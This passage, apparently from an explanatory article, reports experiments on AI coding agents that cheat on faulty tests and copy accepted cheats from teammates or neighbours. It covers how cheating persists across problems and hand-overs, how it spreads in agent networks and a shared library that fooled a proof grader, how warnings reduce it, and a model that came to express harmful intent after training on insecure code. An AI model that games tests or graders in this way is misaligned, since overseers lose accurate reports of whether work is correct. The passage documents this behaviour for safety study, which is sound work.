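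Another result fits neither explanation well. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, while none of those that saw an empty record did. The agents that saw the failures had no cheat to copy and no sign that cheating was allowed, but they had learned that honest code would fail. Agents that see an accepted cheat can learn this too, if every honest entry beside it is marked as rejected. A cleaner test would tell every agent in advance that correct code must fail, then independently vary whether agents see how to cheat and whether they see that cheating is allowed.

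Similarly, what a model learns from an action in training depends partly on whether someone asked for it. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model that learned to write insecure code also began expressing a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same.

### Whether the cheating lasts

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem, even though the record for that problem was empty. When both problems came in the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. Most of the agents that saw the cheat had probably cheated on the first problem themselves, so they may have been following their own example as well as their teammate's. When a fresh agent took over with only the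 first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no entry carried a mark. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

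An honest teammate could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record had no marks, one such warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning. Vaid therefore suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before acceptance. Nobody has tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

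Cheats also spread when no experimenter plants them. The technology site tbreak describes a case in which one agent in a team of 100 working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the automatic grader. The team had honestly solved 37 problems before the trick spread through a shared library and helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

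In such cases, it is hard to tell how much of the cheating comes from copying. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in one incident, agents probably would not have found the message board where others shared exploits if they hadn't already been looking for ways to cheat.
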